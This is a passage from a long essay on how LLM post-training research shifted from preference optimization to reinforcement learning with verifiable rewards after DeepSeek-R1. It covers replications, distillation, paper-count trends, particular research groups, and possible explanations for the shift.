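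The final R1 was less than two points better than R1-Zero on AIME and about four points worse on GPQA Diamond. The extra stages mostly made the model a usable assistant. They also required human work. For the first stage, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more natural style, DeepSeek-V3 imitated the rewritten versions, and people checked the results. The second stage included a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains this order as a way to first establish fragile reasoning skills with dependable rewards.

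DeepSeek released the weights of both models, along with several smaller models distilled from R1, meaning that they were trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers, with no reinforcement learning. Training a small model to copy R1's reasoning worked better than applying R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to it directly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at the company MiroMind and several universities, lists the distilled models' scores on AIME 2024. A distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5%, and one with 32 billion reached 72.6%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning instead reached only 47%.

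DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI, but it did not release its training data or the settings for its supervised and reinforcement learning stages, so groups that tried to reproduce R1 in the spring of 2025 had to work out both for themselves. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The expanded January 2026 version of the original paper supplies many of the missing details. It lists the reinforcement learning data as 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, as well as general prompts. It also gives the learning rates, batch sizes and length limits.

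### The first replications

Guo and colleagues concluded that reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation for reinforcement learning, rather than on large-scale human annotation. Academic groups could find questions and write verifiers, and in March 2025 several teams published tests of this approach on models much smaller than DeepSeek's.

*DAPO* trained the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 17,000 mathematics problems. To make answers easy to check, it selected or rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

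Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47% with a model of the same size. The team then added several changes one after another and reached 50%. Better treatment of answers that ran past the length limit, which by default were penalized even if their reasoning was sound, added nine points. Discarding groups in which the answers were all correct or all wrong added another eight. Each of these figures depends on the changes already in place.

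*DAPO* also loosened GRPO's clipping. Under the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the objective stops rewarding further increases. Raising the limit to 1.28 let rare tokens gain more probability and kept the model's answers varied. This change partly rediscovered an unpublished DeepSeek setting. The expanded R1 paper later reported that DeepSeek had set the corresponding limit at 11 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage and had found that a low limit hurt performance.

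The team released its code and data, but repeating the experiment required much more computation than Zephyr's DPO run, which had taken a few hours on 16 chips. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached a similar result without GRPO. The team trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using standard PPO, simple rule-based rewards and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The team reported that its larger model beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a set of 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond, in a tenth of the training steps. The number of answers per step can vary widely between projects, so a tenth of the steps does not necessarily mean a tenth of the compute.

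DeepSeek's own comparison also suggests that GRPO was convenient but not essential. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning, which took extra runs.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested R1-Zero's approach on ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, found that Qwen2.5, which most earlier replications had used, could follow instructions and reflect on its answers before any reinforcement learning. The base models also behaved differently from one another during training, so success with Qwen was weak evidence about other models. However, the team did observe an "aha moment" in small models outside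 the Qwen family.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project used distillation. According to Zhang and colleagues, it collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. A program checked most of the solutions, and a Llama model judged 12% of them. A subset of 94,000 problems produced better results than the full set, perhaps because the remaining problems were easier. Although the problems had checkable answers, the model learned by imitating R1's solutions, so this work replicated R1's distilled models rather than its reinforcement learning.

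The table compares this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. The scores come from *DAPO* and from Zhang and colleagues. Light-R1 and LIMO started from a version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, while the other models started from the base version.

| Model | Developer | Method | Training problems or examples | AIME 2024 |
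|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero-Qwen | DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | Not disclosed at release | 47 |
| DAPO | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepSeek | Imitation of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | Qihoo 360 | Imitation of R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | 73.0 |
| LIMO | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Imitation of R1 and other sources | 817 | 57.1 |

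Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model with about a tenth of the examples, and LIMO used only 817 examples to beat both reinforcement learning runs. These small datasets took more resources to produce than their size suggests, because their developers selected them from very large pools of problems, which in LIMO's case began with tens of millions. Imitation also required access to a strong reasoning model that had already been trained.

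Some of the benchmark scores may be too high. Of the imitation datasets that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only Light-R1 and LIMO had reports that described proper checks for overlap with popular reasoning tests. Light-R1's developers found that several public datasets, including Open-R1's, contained material that compromised part of the 500-problem MATH test. The datasets were also narrower than DeepSeek's. All eight open datasets in the survey covered mathematics, but only one included tasks such as writing and role-play, which made up a quarter of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

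University researchers helped turn R1 into a public method, often with company partners and nearly always with models built by companies. Universities and companies worked together on the replications *DAPO*, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, while Open-R1 was a company's project.

### Who moved first?

STaR gave universities an early claim to the central idea, and a company introduced GRPO. Ai2 and its university partners named RLVR and released working code in November 2024. By then, a well-equipped group could have combined rule-based rewards, GRPO and an open base model on its own. But nobody had published evidence that this combination, with long answers and a strong enough base model, could bring a model close to o1.

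The method's availability therefore does not explain when researchers adopted it. *DAPO*, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* all framed their work around R1, and the first two compared their results with DeepSeek's scores. Neither STaR nor Tülu 3 had set off a comparable rush to reproduce its results. o1 had shown that the potential gains were large, but OpenAI had not published a recipe that researchers could reproduce.

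This order of events fits the view that academics followed the leading companies, but it also fits a more practical explanation, which is that R1 provided a recipe, an impressive score, open weights and visible reasoning that could be used to train other models, all at once. Since research takes months, some of the papers published in March 2025 may have begun as responses to o1.

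## How large was the shift, and who moved?

The replications of March 2025 came from a few well-equipped teams, so they are weak evidence of what most researchers were doing. Counts of papers are broader evidence. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of widely noticed reinforcement learning papers mentioned RLHF in mid-2024, and that about 65% mentioned GRPO by early 2025. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers at five large conferences and found that reinforcement learning had grown steadily since 2017, with no sudden break. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns methods within reinforcement learning and the second concerns the growth of the field as a whole. Neither team tracked whether individual researchers changed what they worked on.

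### Which papers people noticed

Paper Espresso is a website built by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. It summarizes papers from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for new papers they find notable. The feed includes 2–3% of the papers posted each month on arXiv, a public archive where AI researchers usually post their work. Between May 2023 and April 2026, Paper Espresso processed 13,388 papers.

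Google's Gemini model reads each paper's title, abstract and, when available, full text, then writes two or three topic labels and four to six keywords, such as "GRPO". The labels have no set wording, so a further step each month merges those with the same meaning. Du and colleagues placed 1,268 papers under reinforcement learning and calculated the share that mentioned each keyword in each month.

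The larger group of papers on large language models changed in the same direction. RLHF and DPO became less common as keywords, while GRPO, RLVR and chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning) became more common. By mid-2025, reinforcement learning was the leading topic in the whole collection.

These figures reflect what Daily Papers users noticed as well as what researchers wrote. After R1, a paper on GRPO was probably more likely to attract votes than an equally good paper on DPO, and the data cannot separate that effect from a change in the number of papers written. The dataset also omits authors' employers, so it does not distinguish university papers from company papers.

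The percentages are also rough because the monthly counts are small. The collection gained an average of about 36 reinforcement learning papers a month over the whole period, and most months before the surge must have had fewer, so a quarter of a month's papers in mid-2024 was probably fewer than ten.

GRPO works with any reward, so a paper that uses it to train a model on human preferences could carry both the RLHF and GRPO keywords. The 65% is therefore not the share of papers that used verifiable rewards. Du and colleagues describe the change as a pivot from preference-based to verifiable-reward training. The rise of the RLVR keyword supports a shift in that direction, but the shift may be smaller than GRPO's share suggests.

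Du and colleagues also measured how quickly topics usually rise and fall. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers and then lost half of that share within a month. This may not be good evidence that a decline as rapid as RLHF's is normal, because the calculation included topics with as few as 15 papers in total. One or two papers can double or halve the monthly share of such a small topic, so many of these sudden declines are probably noise. Instruction tuning, a larger and more practical topic, took seven months to lose half its share.

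### Steady growth at five conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban, at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, studied 80,814 papers that five conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. ACL covers language research, CVPR covers computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Software picked out key phrases from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, then merged different wordings of the same idea.

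A keyword analysis of five conferences looked for topics that stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences at once. Large language models fit this pattern. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning did not fit, because its count rose every year, from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew almost as fast, from 2,445 to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

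The trend in this total can stay smooth while the topics within it change. The total includes research on robots and games unrelated to language models, and it counts work on rewards from people together with work on rewards from a verifier. A group that published one paper on RLHF in 2024 and one on GRPO in 2025 would add one paper to the count each year. Khanbayov and Kurban observe that topics within reinforcement learning replaced one another. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed record of past behaviour, had been growing quickly in 2022. Over the next three years, its count never exceeded 1.6 times the 2022 level, although the number of papers at the five conferences more than doubled.

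Switches from DPO to GRPO, however, should raise the number of papers labeled as reinforcement learning, because DPO avoids reinforcement learning and many DPO papers may not carry the label. Khanbayov and Kurban report that growth accelerated in 2024 and 2025, and they suggest that RLHF and reasoning research contributed. They do not report separate counts for RLHF, DPO or GRPO that would test this.

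Timing matters at least as much, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and most of the papers in the 2025 data were finished before then or soon after.

| Conference | Submissions closed | Papers in the 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | October 2024 | 3,703 |
| CVPR | November 2024 | 2,862 |
| ICML | End of January 2025 | 3,402 |
| ACL | February 2025 | 4,547 |
| NeurIPS | May 2025 | 5,286 |

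Only NeurIPS had a deadline more than a few weeks after R1's release, and it supplied 27% of the study's papers. Reinforcement learning accounted for 9.6% of NeurIPS papers, compared with 8.8% at ICLR, whose deadline fell before R1. The difference is small, and the two conferences attract somewhat different work. The study also leaves out workshops, where new topics often appear first. Its data therefore end just as papers prompted by R1 were starting to arrive, and cannot show whether a sharp shift followed.

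The narrower keyword "reasoning" did jump, from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 1.1% of the total. Some of this growth may be a response to o1, and the keyword also covers reasoning tests and prompting methods, which involve no training. Khanbayov and Kurban expect the topic to reach 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027. They based the forecast on a set of warning signs, but only 19 of the 71 topics that showed these signs in 2022 went on to triple.

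### ICLR before and after R1

ICLR submissions allow a better comparison because the conference publishes them, including most of those it rejects. The ICLR 2025 deadline was about three weeks after o1's release and more than three months before R1's. The ICLR 2026 deadline was in September 2025, eight months after R1's release, which was enough time to start and finish a project.

The conference also grew. According to ICLR (2026), submissions rose 68%, from 11,603 to 19,525, and accepted papers rose from 3,704 to 5,357. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, lists slightly more submissions in both years, partly because ICLR counts only valid submissions in the required format.

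Paper Copilot shows the eight most common keywords that authors attach to their submissions each year. It counts different spellings separately, such as "Reinforcement Learning" and "reinforcement learning", so the table adds them together. The figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

| | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions listed | 11,672 | 19,809 | 1.7 times |
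| "Reinforcement learning", two spellings | 436 (3.7%) | 1,200 (6.1%) | 2.8 times |
| "LLM" or "large language model(s)", four spellings | 1,366 (11.7%) | 2,620 (13.2%) | 1.9 times |

The last row may count a paper twice if its authors listed both "LLM" and "Large Language Models". Even so, reinforcement learning clearly grew faster than both the conference and research on language models. If its share of submissions had stayed the same, about 740 submissions to ICLR 2026 would have had the keyword. The actual number was about 460 higher.

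The NeurIPS 2025 deadline, in May, fell between those of ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026. The capitalized spelling appeared on 2.0% of submissions to ICLR 2025, 3.1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers (174 of 5,526, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*), and 4.0% of submissions to ICLR 2026. These figures suggest a rise throughout 2025, but they aren't directly comparable because nearly all of the listed NeurIPS papers had been accepted, while most of the ICLR submissions had not.

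These data show that reinforcement learning rose, but not that preference work fell. None of the terms "DPO", "RLHF", "preference optimization", "alignment", "GRPO", "RLVR" or "reasoning" was among the eight most common keywords in either year. The eighth keyword appeared on 161 submissions in 2025 and 329 in 2026, so no exact spelling of any of these terms can have appeared on more. "Alignment" could have doubled or nearly disappeared within those limits. The reinforcement learning counts also exclude papers that listed only "RLHF", so the earlier total missed some preference work.

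PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for ICLR 2026 alone, sorting 2,260 papers on large language models and similar systems into overlapping categories. Reasoning and the use of extra computation at answering time account for 941 papers (41.6%), while alignment, RLHF and preference optimization together account for 503 (22.3%). Preference work therefore continued a year after R1, though the second category probably includes papers that involve no preferences, since "alignment" has several technical uses. The blog does not explain how it matched papers to categories, and it gives no figures for 2025, so 22.3% could be a rise or a fall.

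The counts depend heavily on the matching rules. PIRA Blog assigned 17% of ICLR 2026 posters to reinforcement learning or RLHF, nearly three times the share of submissions with the exact keyword. Some of the gap may come from comparing accepted papers with submissions, but it is too large to treat the two counts as measures of the same thing. Subtracting one source's figure from another's could therefore show a trend that does not exist.

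One analysis compares two years of ACL papers by the same method, but its evidence is weak. *ACL 2025 → 2026 Research Topic Trend Analysis*, published on the personal website sotaro.io, reports that reinforcement learning rose from 3% to 8% of papers and reasoning from 11% to 15%, while alignment and fairness fell from 9% to 6%. It also lists three papers as 2% of one year's sample and five papers as 3% of the other's, which implies about 150 papers in each sample. At that size, the fall in alignment and fairness is about five papers and could easily be chance. The rise in reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss as chance, and it agrees with the much larger ICLR counts.

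### A falling share without anyone leaving

Even a reliable fall in the share of preference papers would not show that anyone had moved. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers one year, and 250 of them are about preferences. The next year it has 1,700 papers, and the same people write another 250 about preferences. The share drops from 25% to 15% because all 700 additional papers are about other topics, even though nobody has left preference research. Keeping the share at 25% would have taken another 175 preference papers.

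The example is close to what happened at ICLR. Submissions rose by 68% from 2025 to 2026, so a topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost about 40% of its share. Any topic whose share fell by less than that still grew in number of papers. Paper Copilot lists 7,304 submissions for ICLR 2024 and 19,814 for ICLR 2026, so over those two years a topic with a constant number of papers would have kept only 37% of its share.

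The same arithmetic applies to the Daily Papers data, which shows RLHF's share of reinforcement learning papers. The total number of these papers multiplied during 2025. If RLHF appeared in five of 20 papers one month and five of 80 a year later, its share would fall from 25% to about 6%, even though the number of RLHF papers stayed the same.

Absolute numbers of papers can also mislead. If 100 researchers left preference optimization and 100 doctoral students replaced them, the number of papers might not change, so finding out who moved requires tracking individual authors.

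### How to tell movers from newcomers

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) examines a related question about researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer. These researchers traditionally publish at ACL and its sister conferences. The paper examines whether they were moving to general machine learning conferences such as ICLR, and whether the change came from established researchers or new ones.

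The study began with 5,403 people who had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and had worked mainly in that field. Of these, 4,181 published at least one more NLP paper from 2021 onwards. The study compared each person's later papers with their earlier ones, so growth in the field and the arrival of new people could not by themselves produce a change. On average, the share of a person's papers that went to general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points.

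Jurgens analysed newcomers separately, using each researcher's first three NLP papers as first author. The share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% among those who started in 2019 to 21% among those who started in 2024. Established researchers had moved to these conferences, and newcomers were increasingly starting there.

The numbers track moves between conferences, not training methods, so they don't directly measure how many people left preference optimization. But the study shows how much the answer can depend on how topics are defined. When Jurgens sorted papers into broad subfields, people who had changed conferences seemed to be working on much the same subjects as before, as did people who had stayed. When he sorted the papers into 50 finer groups, the people who had changed conferences had drifted noticeably further from their earlier subjects.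 Similarly, someone who went from DPO to GRPO would count as having stayed if the topic were "post-training" or "language models", but as having moved if preferences and verifiable rewards were separate topics.

He left out 1,222 of the original 5,403 people because they had no NLP paper in the later period. A similar study of preference researchers would lose some people who had joined companies that publish little. They might have moved to verifiable rewards sooner than anyone else, but their papers would not show it.

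A comparable study of the shift after R1 would take everyone who had written several preference papers by September 2024 and classify their papers through 2026. It would do the same for people publishing on post-training for the first time. The counts from Daily Papers and the conferences do not track researchers over time, so the evidence about who moved comes from individual cases.

### What particular groups did

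The cases below show that "moving" covers several different kinds of change, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of research groups moved. They involve prominent groups whose work is easy to follow, and such groups tend to have more computing power, more company partners and more reason to take up a new topic early.

Ganqu Cui, Lifan Yuan, Ning Ding and others at Tsinghua University and partner institutions created UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr, in 2023. In April 2024, many of the same people published *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, which applied preference learning to mathematics and programming. The preferred steps led to correct solutions, so the group was already replacing quality judgments with correctness checks several months before o1.

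Cui, Yuan and colleagues next developed PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, 2025), which adds a score for each token to RLVR's single score for the whole answer. Such scores normally require people or another model to label the steps of many solutions. PRIME avoids this by training a second model only on whether final answers were right. Each token's score is DPO's implicit reward, calculated for that token from the second model and a reference model. The second model keeps learning as the main model writes new answers and a verifier checks them, which makes it harder for the main model to exploit outdated scores.

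The group released PRIME's model and code at the start of January 2025, before R1, and the paper followed in February. These researchers clearly moved to reinforcement learning, but R1 cannot have caused the move. They also kept using a central piece of preference optimization, so a keyword count that classifies PRIME as reinforcement learning would miss much of what it drew from the earlier work.

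Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, from the University of Virginia and Princeton University, published SimPO, one of the best-known variants of DPO, in May 2024. A year later all three had moved to RLVR with *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a study of what a model learns from correct and incorrect answers. Chen's group continued to use preferences, however. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained models to reason at length before answering everyday requests, as R1 does, but scored the answers with a reward model based on preferences.

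DPO's six authors did not move as a group. Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn co-wrote *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, a paper about training models to search for solutions, which appeared in January 2025, shortly before R1. Both also worked on OpenVLA, an open model for controlling robots. Finn had specialized in robot learning well before DPO, and preference tuning of language models was one of several projects for her, so it would be misleading to say that she left alignment for reasoning.

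Ai2 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without dropping preference optimization. In Tülu 3, RLVR followed the two stages used in Tülu 2, and Olmo 3 kept the same order in 2025. A study that assigned each institution a single method would therefore misclassify Ai2.

Hugging Face went from Zephyr in 2023 to Open-R1 in January 2025, and Lewis Tunstall and Leandro von Werra worked on both. Open-R1 mainly trained models to imitate R1's solutions, so Hugging Face moved to reasoning but mostly not to reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face and Ai2 cases are not fully independent, because Lambert worked on both Zephyr and the Tülu models.

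Other university researchers were still publishing on preferences well after R1. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, by Peter Chen, Xiaopeng Li, Xi Chen and Tianyi Lin, appears in a Hugging Face dataset of accepted ICML papers and was selected as a spotlight paper at the 2026 conference. It deals with preference training for conflicting goals, where simply averaging the goals can make training unstable. Lin, at Columbia University, had published another preference method, ComPO, with Peter Chen, Xi Chen and Wotao Yin in May 2025. Both papers came out when GRPO was already popular, so at least some researchers continued to choose preferences despite a well-known alternative.

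Natasha Jaques's group at the University of Washington is a clearer example of a group that kept working on preferences after R1. In 2024 it published *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, on reward models that can represent users who disagree with one another. In 2025 it published *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, which trains a model to learn about the user during a conversation. But Jaques also worked on automatic rewards in a separate project, *SPIRAL* (2025), in which models improve their reasoning by playing games against themselves and the rules of the game determine who wins.

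Eric Zelikman fits neither category because he co-wrote STaR in 2022, before most academic work on preference tuning had begun. Researchers like him were already working in this area when interest in verifiable rewards grew, so their papers add to the 2025 total even though they did not change direction.

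## Why did researchers move?

Researchers rarely say in their papers why they dropped an earlier topic, so most of the evidence about causes comes from timing and from changes in their circumstances. There are five plausible explanations. University groups may have followed the companies' results, or they may have responded to R1 because they could reproduce it. Small reinforcement learning experiments may have become affordable. Researchers may have expected clearer results from checkable answers than from judgments of quality, and new preference losses may have been bringing smaller and smaller gains.

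### Did companies set the agenda?

One explanation is that academics take up a method after a leading company shows that it works, because they want their research to matter for the best models. Careers may also play a part, since students who hope to work at an AI company have good reason to learn the method it uses. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's annual AI Index showing that the share of new AI doctoral graduates going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022.

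Zhao and colleagues also measured how similar academic and industrial research had become. They took 17,783 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2000 and 2022 and trained a model to find the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in them. For each year, they compared how often university papers and company papers mentioned each item. The two groups grew more alike over the period, most quickly after 2018, when pretrained language models became dominant in the field.

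This does not show whether universities followed companies, companies followed universities, or both picked up the same new tools. One part of the study matched university papers from 2009 and 2014 only with earlier company papers, so it could not have found that universities led. The citations point to influence in both directions. Companies' share of citations grew after 2013, but university papers still received more than half of all citations, even among citations by company authors. The data end in 2022, too early to cover either the surge in preference work or the shift away from it.

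Other studies have measured attention, topics and authorship:

- *Attention.* *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 AI papers. Work funded by large technology companies made up a declining share of papers at top conferences, but its influence on citations kept growing.
- *Topics.* *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that academic papers cover a wider range of topics than industrial ones, and that a single industrial co-author goes with a topic closer to industry's interests. The co-author may have influenced the topic, but people also choose collaborators who already share their interests.
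- *Authorship.* According to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about 80% of joint papers have an academic first author, who usually does most of the writing. That counts against a simple picture of companies in charge, but a doctoral student on an internship can be first author of a paper on a topic that the company chose.

Companies also write few papers on their own. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) sorted AI preprints by their authors' employers. Of the 2025 preprints they could classify, about 65% came only from academic institutions and 9% only from companies. Joint papers were less common than they would be if authors paired up at random. Some shortfall is expected because colleagues tend to write together, but the result suggests that most academics would have learned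 of companies' ideas by reading about them rather than by working with company staff.

These measurements show that companies had the attention and connections to set an agenda, but not that they did so in 2025. None of them shows whether company papers on a topic predict later university papers better than the reverse.

The companies had not stopped training on preferences, which is a problem for this explanation. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the start of that year, Lambert wrote that all the leading laboratories still relied on human data for parts of post-training. R1's final training stage also used preference rewards. Academics who copied what companies did would have kept working on both methods. The explanation is more plausible if academics followed the most impressive published result and paid less attention to the rest of the training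 recipe.

### A recipe that others could follow

OpenAI (with o1) and DeepSeek (with R1) both reported large gains from reinforcement learning, but only DeepSeek released weights and described its method. If that openness mattered, the response to R1 should have been larger and more uniform than the response to o1.

Researchers responded to o1, or at least worked on the same problem in the months after it, but their projects went in different directions. Ai2 added RLVR as a short last stage in Tülu 3, a Tsinghua group worked on scores for each token in PRIME, and Rafailov, Finn and others studied how to train models to search for solutions. Lambert's post, which discusses o1 but not R1, illustrates the uncertainty. He was optimistic about open replications of o1, but he expected the first ones to be scaled-up versions of existing post-training. He thought OpenAI had combined large-scale reinforcement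 learning with some special pretraining, which outsiders could not easily copy.

DeepSeek's paper removed much of that uncertainty by reporting that GRPO and rule-based rewards were enough, given a strong base model. Within about a hundred days, there were enough follow-up projects for Zhang and colleagues to survey. The projects shared a target and often a method, so their results were easy to compare.

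R1's weights and its published recipe helped different groups. DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo started from other companies' base models and needed only the recipe. Projects that trained models to imitate R1 needed R1 itself, because they used its reasoning as training data. The datasets in the survey range from 817 examples to 1.4 million, and most of their solutions came from R1. Nobody could have built equivalent datasets from o1, because its full reasoning was hidden.

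DeepSeek may also have encouraged research by withholding its data and training settings. Zhang and colleagues say that many replication studies appeared for this reason. Researchers knew enough about R1 to get started, and they could publish what they worked out for themselves. A complete release might have led to more use of the method but fewer papers about how to make it work.

However, openness alone did not cause the shift. Tülu 3 was more open than R1, but its gains from RLVR were much smaller, and it drew a much smaller response. The comparison with o1 is also limited because R1 was released only four months after o1, so some work that looks like a response to R1 may have begun as a response to o1.

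### What a small experiment cost

GRPO with a verifier needs fewer large networks than RLHF did, so a university group could run a small experiment on a few GPUs. This lower hardware requirement is one possible explanation for the move.

The available figures support the claim that small experiments were affordable, but not that they were cheaper than DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared post-training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its roughly 240 training runs, most of them without reinforcement learning, used about 235 H100 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. The table compares its average run with runs by Tunstall and colleagues (Zephyr) and by Wu and colleagues (*It Takes Two*).

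| Run | Model size | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 7 billion | 16 A100 GPUs | 2–4 hours | 32–64 |
| Wu and colleagues, GRPO on a Qwen model | 1.5 billion | 4 GPUs | 8.5 hours | 34 |
| Wu and colleagues, GRPO on a distilled reasoning model | 1.5 billion | 4 GPUs | 38.4 hours | 154 |
| Li, average of all methods | 0.5 to 7 billion | 1 or 2 H100 GPUs | About an hour or less | About 1 |

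The computation that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO was only enough to train a model about a fifth of that size with GRPO. This comparison is rough because the runs used different GPUs and different amounts of data.

Li's direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Each GRPO run needed two GPUs, while each DPO run needed one. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the best methods that trained on fixed data and scored slightly lower. With 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored best, but it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used twice as many GPUs, or about 12 times the GPU-hours. Li left GRPO out of the experiments with larger models because of the extra hardware it required.

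The cost of labels did not push researchers away from preferences either. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that a human comparison cost about $5 to $20, while one from a model cost less than a cent. At those prices, one comparison for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would cost between $320,000 and $1.28 million from people, but less than $640 from a model. A verifier's checks cost even less, but saving a few hundred dollars is a weak reason to change fields. Full post-training recipes were expensive with either kind of reward. Lambert put the cost of Tülu 3 at over $1 million, even though Ai2 bought no human data for it.

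Affordability explains who could take up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards better than it explains why researchers left DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) had already described DPO as more efficient than PPO in computation, speed and engineering effort. A group that cared mainly about cost would have stayed with DPO or trained a model to imitate R1. One dataset for such imitation in Zhang and colleagues' survey, s1K-1.1, has only 1,000 examples, chosen for training with minimal resources.

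### Answers that a program can check

Open-ended answers are difficult to judge, and errors in judgment carry over into research results. The language model that judged AlpacaEval, the test on which Tülu 2 improved most, had a well-documented tendency to favour longer answers. A preference method that only lengthened a model's answers could therefore raise its win rate and look like progress.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for answer length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. A statistical model predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates how often the tested model would win if length played no part. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98 (1 means identical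 rankings). The uncorrected test therefore already ranked models quite well overall, but the bias mattered more for comparisons between similar models, such as two that differed only in their preference loss.

Judges also make ordinary mistakes. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) used a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters to compare answers to 200 prompts, and estimated that the model was right 70% of the time. Suppose a new method really gives the better answer to 60% of prompts. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, the expected win rate is only 54%, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a real advantage could easily look like chance.

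Mathematics problems with known answers remove most of the difficulty of judging a model's answers. Researchers can report the share of correct answers, and reviewers don't have to trust a judge's taste. These tests have faults too, such as sensitivity to how a model formats its answer, but researchers can agree much more easily on what counts as correct.

The timing fits this explanation less well. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021, and their answers were as easy to check in 2023 as in 2025. AlpacaEval's length correction appeared in 2024, so preference researchers had fixed that fault before the shift began. They could also use checkable tests without giving up DPO. *PORT* (June 2024) applied preference training to pairs of correct solutions and versions with altered digits, and measured the results on GSM8K. The wish for clear results can explain why researchers liked mathematics, but it doesn't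 by itself explain why the shift came in 2025.

### The search for a better DPO loss

If few of the many alternatives to the DPO loss outperformed it, researchers had good reason to look elsewhere for new results.

Li tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, running each method five times with different random seeds. Every method trained on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and Li tested the resulting models on GSM8K. With 19 comparisons, one or two may look successful by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05.

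| Loss | Average GSM8K score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

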